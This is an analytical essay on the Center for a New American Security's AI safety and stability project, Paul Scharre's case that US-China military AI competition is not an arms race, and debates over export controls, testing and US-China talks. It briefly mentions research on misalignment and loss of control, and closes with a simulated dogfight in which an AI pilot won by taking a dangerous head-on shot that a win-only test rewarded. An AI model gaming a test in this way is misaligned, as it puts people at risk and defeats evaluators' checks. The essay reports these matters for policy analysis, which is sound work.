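# AI competition and AI stability in the work of the Center for a New American Security, and its critics

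## The Center for a New American Security and its AI safety project

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that studies national security and defence policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and its researchers have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. Much of that work aims both to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, including military AI, and to prevent the competition from causing accidents, escalation or unintended war. Paul Scharre, the centre's executive vice president, has argued for both. Critics doubt that these aims are compatible, and some think that CNAS leans towards confrontation or is too close to its funders.

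CNAS is a nonprofit organisation that calls itself bipartisan. Its founders, board members and scholars have moved in and out of the Defense and State Departments, the White House, the Central Intelligence Agency and Congress, and it considers preparing future national security leaders part of its mission. The bipartisan label is open to some dispute, because InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups, describes the leadership as former Democratic officials and politicians. The profile also reports that CNAS took in about $14.1 million in 2024, and that the Defense Department announced in 2026 that it would limit its institutional ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

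CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, and each publication carries the views of its authors alone. An argument about selling chips to China or about autonomous weapons is therefore the view of a named author in a given year, not a CNAS position. But CNAS does choose which projects to start, whom to hire and whose money to take, and it publishes unsigned project descriptions and press releases under its own name. Those texts are fair evidence of the institution's priorities, even if they commit no researcher to a conclusion.

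### Paul Scharre

Scharre came to the subject as a soldier, having led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME that when his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007, he expected a technician in a heavy suit, but the disposal team sent out a small robot. He later worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's top civilian staff. According to his CNAS staff biography, he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

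He left the Pentagon in 2013 and went to CNAS, first as a fellow. From 2017 he ran its Technology and National Security Program, and in April 2021 CNAS made him director of studies, in charge of its research agenda, publications and research staff (CNAS 2021). For some years, the centre's best-known writer on AI therefore also managed the programme its other writers contributed to.

Both halves of his argument appear in the TIME profile. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he warned that if the United States moved too slowly it "could cede military dominance" to China. In the interview, he said he did not know why more people weren't worried about the speed of AI progress. He predicted accidents with weaponised AI and acknowledged that some systems might prove "simply too dangerous to build or deploy". He feared that without domestic regulation or international treaties, countries could end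 up in a dangerous arms race, in which rivals build up abnormally fast in response to each other. He admitted that his worry about accidents was a minority view among national security people, most of whom put staying ahead first.

### The project as launched in 2022

On 17 August 2022 CNAS announced a multi-year project on AI safety and stability and gave two reasons for it. First, governments were putting AI into military and intelligence work although the systems, which Scharre called "powerful but brittle", still had serious flaws and could fail in unexpected ways. Second, in competition between states, what one country does with military AI affects the others and can leave all of them less stable. Stability here means that rivals have little incentive to strike first and that crises do not escalate by accident. Reliable systems alone would not ensure stability, because a weapon that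 works perfectly could still frighten a neighbour into a hasty response.

CNAS set out three lines of effort:

- anticipating, preventing and mitigating catastrophic AI failures
- improving the Defense Department's processes for safe, secure and trusted AI
- understanding and shaping opportunities for "compute governance"

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, a fuller description published after the launch, includes unauthorised use as well as accidents among the failures. The Defense Department work focuses on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks meant to show that a military system works as intended. The Pentagon has long tested aircraft and missiles. CNAS asked what sort of testing suits machine learning, and what new standards and metrics the department would need for it. Its staff planned to pursue this mainly through direct contact with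 officials, scientists in the department's laboratories and the defence industry.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute governance is based on the idea that the most capable models need a great deal of compute, so whoever controls the hardware has some control over who can build them. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) put the share of the world's compute located in the United States at 74.4 percent, with almost 94 percent of that in private hands.

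US export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, mainly to China. They have forced Chinese laboratories to train their models on less capable chips. When Washington decided to allow sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Janet Egan and James Sanders objected. According to CNAS's (2026) summary of their case, the sales threaten a key advantage that American AI holds over China's.

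At the launch CNAS also called for work on confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps between rivals, such as notifications, shared rules or talks, that reduce the risk of accidental war. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had earlier recommended $101,187 for a CNAS working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to study such measures for military AI. In CNAS's separate *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, researchers looked for ways AI might stabilise relations between states as well as destabilise them.

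Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2022 project. It first put its grant to CNAS at $4,816,710 over three years, then changed the figure to $5,149,398 in April 2024. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's advice, dates this support to July 2022, a month before the launch, and lists a second three-year grant of $8,324,325. Both grants are for general work on AI policy and governance, so some of the money may have gone to research outside the project. Spread evenly, the first grant comes to about $1.7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the centre's 2024 revenue, and the second to about $2.8 million, roughly a fifth. The money came from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which makes Open Philanthropy an unusual funder for a defence think tank.

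### From "Safety" to "Security"

Before the project changed its name from "Safety and Stability", CNAS expanded it from three lines of effort to five, adding one on how China makes decisions about AI and one on Russia. It included Russia because Moscow was willing to put automation and autonomy into its forces, often despite poor performance.

A later description, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, also lists five lines of work. It keeps China, compute and military testing but drops Russia, and it no longer names the centre's Transatlantic Security Program as a participant. A new line, on American economic tools, covers how Washington might shape the global spread of AI and whether its broader economic policies could accidentally damage American leadership in AI.

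The shift is clearest in the line on compute. In the "Safety" version, researchers were to find out which policies and technical developments would make compute easier or harder to control. In the "Security" version, they are to recommend policies that "preserve U.S. advantage and leverage" over computing hardware and, through it, over the most capable AI systems. A Chinese or European scholar could have asked the older question in the same terms. The newer wording starts from an American goal, which is fairly close to taking a position, though the center takes none as an institution.

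The renamed project still covers safety. Its researchers are now also to study misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), loss of control over AI agents, and "systemic risks from U.S.-China AI competition". The earlier statement of aims did not explicitly mention misalignment or loss of control. CNAS has also dropped confidence-building measures, which it had earlier placed among its urgent needs, and now promises more generally to find ways for American and allied policymakers to mitigate risks in the relationship with China.

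CNAS was using the new name by 18 December 2025, when CNAS (2025) announced three hires for its "AI Security and Stability Initiative". It did not explain the change in the announcement. According to the announcement, the centre's researchers had written over the previous year on how to curb the smuggling of AI chips to China, build compute partnerships abroad, reduce the risks of AI-enabled cyber weapons, and make autonomous military systems work together.

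Other parts of CNAS were meanwhile working on military adoption itself. In March 2025 its Defense Program started an initiative on how the United States and its allies could use AI and autonomy in future wars. On 10 November 2026 CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab, which brings together its technology, defence, regional and economic staff. The lab's introductory text, *AI Policy Lab*, states both aims in one sentence: America and its partners should take the gains from AI, keep its dangers in check and "ensure democracies lead".

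### How the two aims can pull apart

That sentence raises the problem of how a rival would react. Faster adoption and a larger lead may well make the United States safer, since they may deter an attack and give it time to test systems properly before fielding them. But Chinese leaders who see the gap widen could rush their own systems into service with less testing, or hand more decisions to machines to keep pace. In a crisis, they could strike early for fear that waiting would leave them weaker. Each of these responses would put Americans in more danger, and the American lead would be part of the cause. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe.

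A lead in AI can be both protective and provocative. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the lead consists of, how much of it the other side can see, and whether the two governments are talking. Three different complaints about CNAS are also easy to confuse here: that its two aims are logically contradictory, that particular policies interfere with each other, and that its authors disagree among themselves.

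The complaint about logic is the weakest, because a world in which the United States leads in AI and no war or disaster follows is coherent. A contradiction requires a further premise, such as that any American lead makes a Chinese attack more likely, which is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Some CNAS authors go further and treat safety as a means to the lead. Egan and colleagues call risk management a prerequisite for progress. They argue that a catastrophic AI incident could set off a public backlash and stall American AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades. This argument is persuasive about accidents and public trust, but it leaves open how China would respond to the lead that good risk management helps to preserve.

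The answer varies by policy. Better TEVV takes time and money, but it makes American systems less likely to misfire whatever China does, though it may also make commanders readier to use them. Export controls are harder to reconcile with stability, because they hold back the government whose cooperation any confidence-building measure needs. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler think there is room for both. CNAS reported in September 2026 that, in their view, Washington and Beijing could agree on measures to prevent accidents without putting unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Agreement will be harder when an effective measure does constrain something that one side badly wants to build.

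This kind of friction can occur within a single report. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes thinks that a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster. He advises American policymakers to open diplomatic channels on AI with China. In the same list, he advises them to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials who read these recommendations together might doubt the purpose of the talks.

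Stokes acknowledges the problem. He writes that rivalry and the need for coordination will exist in "a state of constant tension", which policymakers will have to manage because neither unmanaged competition nor unrealistic cooperation would resolve it. This description seems right. But policymakers would still have to decide, case by case, which aim takes priority, and people who accept Stokes's account could decide quite differently.

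Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from disagreement between authors. The project's reading list includes both "America Can Win the AI Race" and an article whose title makes cooperation with China a condition of staying ahead of it, so readers need to check who wrote each piece before calling an author inconsistent. Under its own rule, CNAS does not have to reconcile its authors' views. But an author who holds both views, as Stokes does and Scharre has for years, still has to reconcile them. Scharre's attempt begins with "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", which is also on the reading list.

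## Scharre's argument that there is no AI arms race

Scharre thinks governments are competing dangerously over military AI, but he denies that the competition is an arms race. He made an early version of this argument in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Killer Apps* (2019), although its subtitle was "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race". He wrote that the real danger for each country was less that it would fall behind than that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems".

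Scharre made the full case two years later in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation of New York helped to fund. By then both opponents and supporters of military AI were using the phrase "arms race", and Scharre thought both were wrong to use it. AI and robotics researchers had warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, wrote in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China" that the United States might lose.

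### Why AI fails Wallace's test

His first premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Countries may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, and Scharre expects the larger long-term advantages to come from that adoption. Such a race can decide which countries are powerful without being an arms race. He cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose 7 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

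The second premise is a definition of an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of at least two countries. The growth must come from military rivalry rather than domestic politics, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. By this definition, a country that modernises its forces to keep up with a rival is not in an arms race unless its spending grows abnormally fast. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some give no number, but Scharre notes that unusually rapid growth in spending or forces is a common criterion.

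Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, but he argues that they do not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion. Private companies were investing far more, but he thought that adding their money would weaken the case for an "arms" race, since little of it went into weapons.

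The 0.7 percent is AI's share of the budget, but Wallace's test is about growth. The share is relevant only to whether AI could make total defence spending grow abnormally fast, and in 2020 it could not. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research overnight, the extra $5 billion would have raised a $700 billion budget by 0.7 percent. Taken literally, Wallace's definition therefore supports Scharre. Under that definition, however, almost no new military technology could cause an arms race in its early years, no matter how fast spending on it rose.

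One of Scharre's own historical examples suggests a narrower count. People call the Anglo-German rivalry before the First World War a naval arms race because of what the two countries spent on warships, whatever was happening to the rest of their defence budgets. The same approach to AI gives a different result. The Pentagon asked for $800 million for AI research in fiscal 2021, according to Aviation Today's *Pentagon and Military Service Budget Requests for AI May See Avionics Application* (2020), and a reported $1.8 billion for 2024. The annual growth rate is

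(1.8 / 0.8)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.31,

or about 31 percent, three times Wallace's threshold. Wallace used inflation-adjusted figures and these are not, but inflation in those years was nowhere near high enough to close the gap.

The $5 billion and the $800 million come from different ways of counting. Bloomberg Government searched the 7,057 lines of the Pentagon's research budget for a dozen or so AI-related keywords and added up the 305 lines that matched. Its total could therefore include the full cost of a drone programme, airframe included, that used some AI software. For 2021, the Pentagon itself counted $841 million, about a sixth of Bloomberg's $5.0 billion. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), a Stanford University survey, warns readers about the gap. Starting from $841 million instead of $800 million lowers the growth rate to 29 percent.

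Neither series is very stable. Bloomberg Government's first figure for fiscal 2020, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, was $4 billion, and its analysts asked whether agencies were inflating their AI programmes to improve their chances of funding. The figure had risen to $5 billion by the time Scharre used it. It then rose to $8.68 billion in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, which would have raised his 0.7 percent to about 1.2 percent. The Pentagon's own count fell between 2020 and 2021, so measuring the rise to $1.8 billion from 2020 instead of 2021 lowers the growth rate again, to about 18 percent a year.

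Even when only AI spending is counted, whether it grew at an arms-race pace depends on the figures used. Bloomberg's revised series grew by less than 7 percent in 2021 and by about 8 percent in the 2022 request, both below Wallace's threshold for an arms race. But The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites the Congressional Research Service for a rise from $600 million to a proposed $2.5 billion over the five years to 2021, or about 33 percent a year. By that count, American military AI spending was already growing at an arms-race pace when Scharre wrote. However, an arms race needs two countries, and Scharre gives no figure for China, so the American figures alone can't establish that there was one.

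### The 2027 budget request

The sums have since grown much larger. In April 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2027. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion of this for drones and defences against them, and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. Most of the drone money would go through a small office called DAWG, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

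The table compares these requests with the earlier counts. The shares for 2020 and 2021 are based on an assumed defence budget of $700 billion, and those for 2027 are based on the department's full request of $1,450 billion.

| What is counted | Fiscal year | Amount | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, Pentagon's own count | 2021 | $0.84 billion | 0.1 percent |
| AI research, keyword count that Scharre used | 2020 | $5.0 billion | 0.7 percent |
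| AI research, revised keyword count | 2020 | $8.68 billion | 1.2 percent |
| AI computing infrastructure | 2027 (request) | $46 billion | 3.2 percent |
| AI and autonomy together | 2027 (request) | $102.5 billion | 7.1 percent |

The last row exaggerates the change because the department calls the drone money a multi-year investment, and the total includes $13.5 billion for a supply network and $14.4 billion for shooting down enemy drones. The computing line is a fairer comparison, and it alone is more than four times the share that Scharre dismissed in 2021.

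The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) would raise total spending by about 42 percent in one year, far above Wallace's threshold, so the threshold would be met without separating AI spending from the rest. Much of the increase is for munitions, critical minerals, ships and barracks, and it is hard to say how much is a response to China. Congress may also refuse a large part of the increase. All of the $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the normal spending bills.

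By August, three of the four defence committees had released bills that kept to the other $1.1 trillion and did not address the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). In September the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, told Breaking Defense (2026) that if the package failed, the department would work with Congress to move key priorities into the regular budget, which would mean cutting or delaying other things. A 42 percent rise implies a 2026 budget of about $1.02 trillion, so without the package the increase would be about 8 percent. Whether American spending in 2027 counts as abnormal on Wallace's definition therefore depends on whether Congress approves the package.

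Private investment also complicates Scharre's argument. He left it out because most of it does not pay for weapons, but the Pentagon now wants to use the same models as businesses, and in its January 2026 AI strategy it plans to draw on "hundreds of billions" in private investment. Companies can therefore add to American military power with money that never appears in a defence budget. This creates a tension between his first and third premises, because the more general-purpose AI is, the less reliably military spending measures how intense the competition is. Scharre could reply that this is why "arms race" is the wrong term. That seems fair, but then the low spending figure is not evidence that the competition is mild.

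### A security dilemma with two dangers

Scharre's alternative is the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis defined it in 1978. Charles Glaser, another scholar of the subject, points out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, because the rival may then be easier to deter. The problem arises when the rival reacts. Glaser thinks that arming is still sensible in some situations, even if the rival will arm in response.

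Both sides can lose by spending heavily and ending up with the same balance of power. They can also lose by making war itself worse, which is what concerns Scharre. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. He thinks AI could similarly make war worse in two ways.

The first is speed. Scharre thought that with the AI of 2021, people and machines working together would make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster. If one military hands decisions to machines to react sooner, its rival may have to follow, even if the decisions get worse. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that decided faster but badly. If both sides keep handing decisions to machines,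 their forces could act faster than political leaders can give orders, which would make a war harder to limit or end.

Scharre compares this to financial markets, where trading algorithms that act in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called the military equivalent a "flash war". Financial regulators now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states have no regulator above them that could impose a pause.

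The comparison with automated trading shows that fast automated systems can produce results that none of their owners intended, but not that this is likely in war. Trading algorithms interact all day in one market, while rival armed forces rarely exchange fire. Navies have had automated defences since the 1980s, but these do a narrow job, and crews have seldom used them in automatic mode in combat. Scharre himself expects the shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades.

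Scharre still accepts "arms race in speed" as a useful description in the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Many people who talk about an AI arms race may mean something like this, and his spending figures are not evidence against that claim.

The second danger is a race to the bottom on safety, in which competitors cut testing and safeguards to field AI systems first. Machine learning can fail in unfamiliar ways, so militaries need new kinds of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which take time. Militaries are also used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Scharre worries that a military that feels it is in a race will accept even more risk.

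His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

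The Osprey is good evidence that a military will skip tests under pressure, sometimes including important ones. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests, and that deadline came from Washington. Scharre's examples from business fit the claim better. He suggests that competition to reach the market first may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

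### What Scharre proposed

The remedies in the 2021 article follow from these dangers:

- better TEVV at home, with training, doctrine and system design that keep people in control of combat
- costly signals, such as spending on safety research and test facilities, which show other states that a government means what it says about safety
- joint declarations, codes of conduct and confidence-building measures with rivals
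- an end to official claims of an "AI arms race", which could encourage other states to take shortcuts

Scharre thought that better test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) was the most important step in the near term, and it needs no cooperation from China or Russia. He cited a 2019 RAND Corporation assessment that found the Pentagon's testing processes "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe and performed properly. He wrote that the United States should compete in military AI but try to shape the competition so that all sides at least keep the risks in mind.

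Scharre saw some progress at the time. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had ordered a new framework for testing AI, and he praised it.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that takes the opposite position. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage on software architecture.

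Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which resembles the fears Scharre listed. He did not explain whether "alignment" meant AI systems that behave as intended or agreement between offices. Either way, he told officials to accept more risk for the sake of speed. He also ordered them to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

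This supports Scharre's prediction better than the Osprey does, because the pressure on testing comes with an explicit appeal to a race against adversaries. But it is only evidence of intentions. The board cannot waive testing that the law requires, and the strategy calls for constant experiments in the field, which could catch some faults early. To confirm the prediction, one would need to know which tests the department has dropped and whether the systems then failed.

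### An "adoption competition"

A few months before the strategy came out, Scharre repeated his position in his interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Again citing Bloomberg, he said that AI made up about 1 percent of the defence budget, and added, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He said that spending on the F-35 fighter contradicted any claim by defence leaders that AI was their top priority. The 2027 budget request has since made the 1 percent figure look dated, though Congress could still bring AI's share closer to it.

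Scharre called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He argued that both militaries will have roughly the same technology, because American laboratories are perhaps six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while the US military is at least five years behind the frontier in using what those laboratories make. In his view, the outcome depends on which military organises itself to experiment and learns what the technology is good for. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, similarly told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, access to operational data and integration with command systems.

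This is probably a better description than "arms race", but using it would do little to prevent the danger that most concerns Scharre. If the winner is whoever adopts AI sooner, testing is an obvious place to save time. Hegseth's strategy treats adoption rates as "decisive variables". Scharre and Hegseth largely agree on what the competition is about but disagree on how to win it, so an official could accept Scharre's description and still choose the policy he warns against.

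### Does the label matter?

Most of Scharre's recommendations would still make sense if AI competition were an arms race. Accident-prone weapons would need testing and rivals would have reason to talk in either case. But whether the competition is an arms race does affect what kind of agreement rivals should seek. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate limits on missiles because missiles can be counted. AI systems "cannot be easily counted", as Scharre notes, so rules about testing and conduct are a more natural aim than limits on numbers.

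Scharre wants officials to stop talking publicly about an arms race because such talk could lead other countries to cut corners. That is plausible, but the 2021 article contains no example of it happening. The January strategy comes closest to one, since it contains both race language and looser testing requirements. But Hegseth may have wanted fewer requirements anyway and used the race to justify the change. Stronger evidence would be Chinese officers citing American statements as a reason to field a system early.

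The phrase "arms race" is hard to get rid of. In December 2025 Scharre appeared on a podcast by the news site Defense One, and the listing on his own think tank's website, *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (CNAS, 2025), describes him as explaining "the Global AI Arms Race".

If, as Scharre argues, a year's lead in AI models "means nothing" to a military that is five years behind in adopting AI, it is less clear what the United States gains militarily by protecting that lead. Yet in the same interview he called computing power a "clear competitive edge" for the United States, provided that Washington enforces its export controls.

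## The case for combining an American lead with safety measures

In his book *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scharre argues for protecting an American lead for reasons that go beyond weapons. He expects AI to change economies and governments as well as armed forces, and he wants democracies to set the rules for its use. The four battlegrounds he thinks countries compete over are data, compute, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms because they spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage.

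Scharre disputes the common assumption that China will win on data because it has more internet users and few limits on state surveillance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a podcast interview about the book, he pointed out that Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion. Data collected for one purpose may also be useless for another. Pictures of Chinese faces, for example, won't help train an AI fighter pilot.

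He thinks the United States is well ahead on compute and talent. Together with Japan and the Netherlands, it controls 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Over half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who take a doctorate there stay. The United States and China are more evenly matched on institutions. Americans invented the aeroplane, but had no real advantage from it by the Second World War. The American and Japanese navies worked out how to use aircraft carriers, while Britain, which had the same technology, fell behind because of quarrels inside its armed forces.

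Scharre's main political worry is surveillance. China has about half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, and eighty countries have bought its policing and surveillance technology. He is most troubled that some governments also copy the laws and norms that go with it. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth 2023), a review of Scharre's book, quotes his warning of "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" if democracies do not lead.

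The book also covers the dangers of racing. According to a review note from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, its topics include how to engineer AI safely when rivalry can lead to a race to the bottom. But about a quarter of the book lists ways in which China oppresses people, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. Siddarth notes that Scharre avoids the term "arms race" but still describes a race to lead in AI. Siddarth thinks avoiding the label does little good, because such contests tend to hold back advances in governance whatever people call them.

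### Four premises

Put together from the book and his interviews, Scharre's case for pursuing both a lead and safety has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI becomes national power.
2. A Chinese lead would be worse for freedom and safety than an American one.
3. An American lead buys time and leverage for safety.
4. Testing, confidence-building measures and talks can keep the competition within bounds.

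If AI brings power and China would misuse it, the United States has a reason to want the lead. Whether that lead would make anyone safer depends on whether the leading country can be careful without falling behind, and whether rivals can compete this hard without a disaster.

### Leadership and national power

Scharre's evidence that leadership in AI becomes power comes mostly from the Industrial Revolution. In CNAS's *America Can Win the AI Race* (2023), he said that Europe's share of world manufacturing was about the same as China's or India's in 1790, but had reached 62 percent by 1900, when China's was 6 percent. He thinks AI is likely to have similar effects, though he told the Council on Foreign Relations that this was "a hypothesis".

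The comparison is better evidence for adopting a technology widely than for inventing it first. Those shares shifted over more than a century, whereas Scharre said in 2023 that China was often only a few months behind on AI breakthroughs. His aeroplane example also supports wide adoption more than early invention. He could reply that chip factories are much harder to copy than algorithms, so a lead in compute could last long enough to matter. A short lead in models might also matter if AI sped up AI research so much that the leader pulled away. But Scharre does not rely on this argument, and he told 80,000 Hours that adoption matters more.

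### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The evidence on freedom is fairly strong. In *Red Lines* (2026), Remler reports that Chinese regulations require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. But an American lead would not guarantee freedom. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel acknowledges that American technology companies abroad often accommodate digital authoritarianism and sometimes actively support it.

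The evidence on safety is more mixed. Drexel thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk. Scharre worries that the Chinese military would field a drone with a high failure rate if Xi Jinping ordered it to. Yet the Chinese officers he has spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted humans to stay in control. He also said China's military might take more risks because it feels it has to catch up. If he is right, an American lead would cause some of the recklessness that makes a Chinese lead look dangerous.

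### What a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can delay a system for more testing and still field it first. If each new generation of models needed three extra months of safety work, Scharre's estimated lead of six to twelve months would be gone after two to four generations, unless American developers made up the time elsewhere. The lead would disappear sooner if Chinese leaders saw it as a threat and sped up, as the security dilemma predicts.

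The leader may also use its advantage for something other than safety, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy suggests that the Pentagon would rather use it to go faster. The lead also belongs to several competing companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that Silicon Valley leaders cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from their American rivals. A company that paused alone would lose ground to those rivals long before China caught up. A national lead therefore provides time for safety only if the government makes the leading companies wait or lets them agree to wait.

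It is also unclear how the lead would give Washington leverage. Scott Singer, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), recalls that the American side brought technical experts to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. So China wants something that Washington could offer, but Singer opposes any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls for "maximum pressure" on export controls to change Beijing's calculations. But such pressure works only if it would ease once Beijing changed course. Controls that Washington would never relax in return for safety give it nothing to bargain with, though they may still protect its lead.

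### Keeping the competition within bounds

Scharre's 2021 remedies were fairly general, but he has since proposed more specific ones, including an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near each other and how to signal what they will do. The rules are meant for peacetime confrontations that neither side wants to turn into a war, and he does not expect them to hold in wartime.

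He has also suggested exploring a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while allowing those that target tanks, radars or ships. Soldiers can climb out of a tank and run away, he said, but they "can't stop being a person". He thinks militaries might accept such a ban because weapons that target people are less useful to them.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before the two leaders met in Beijing that May, Stokes and Remler propose building on a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They want experts from both countries to work out what that means in practice. They also want to extend the talks to conventional weapons and cyberattacks. The two sides could discuss, for example, what should happen if an AI system attacks the wrong computer network or one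 country's drone ship hits the other's.

Stokes and Remler expect critics to say that diplomacy encourages accommodation to Beijing, and reply that it also gives Washington a channel for firm warnings, which can strengthen deterrence. Others may object that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping commitments such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They accept that this calls for vigilance, but point out that Washington already has a policy on military AI and would be promoting standards it has set for itself. This is less reassuring now that AI guidance has to follow Hegseth's strategy.

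In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue AI safety talks and proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Notifications would not limit either country's weapons, so they are easier to agree on but would do little to slow the competition.

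Distrust could still spoil the talks. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain the country. Some CNAS writing would support that suspicion. Remler has urged Washington to treat the dialogue "as part of the competition with China", in the words of CNAS's summary of his article. Three of the centre's experts gave similar advice in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025). Chinese officials read these articles too, though this approach may be the best way to win support for talks in Washington.

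### Testing as a military advantage

Testing sometimes makes weapons more effective as well as safer, and then the two aims conflict less. Scharre describes a Pentagon research project that spent a week training a robot's AI system to detect Marines walking around. The Marines then had to reach the robot from 300 meters away without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one shuffled along under a cardboard box, and another covered himself in fir branches. A sentry that fails like this is both useless and unsafe, and testing it against inventive opponents would help fix both problems.

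An AI system can also be effective without being safe. In a simulated dogfight run by the same agency, an AI pilot beat an experienced human by firing while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Human pilots may not attempt this shot in training because it is too dangerous, but a test that measured only who won would reward the AI for taking it.

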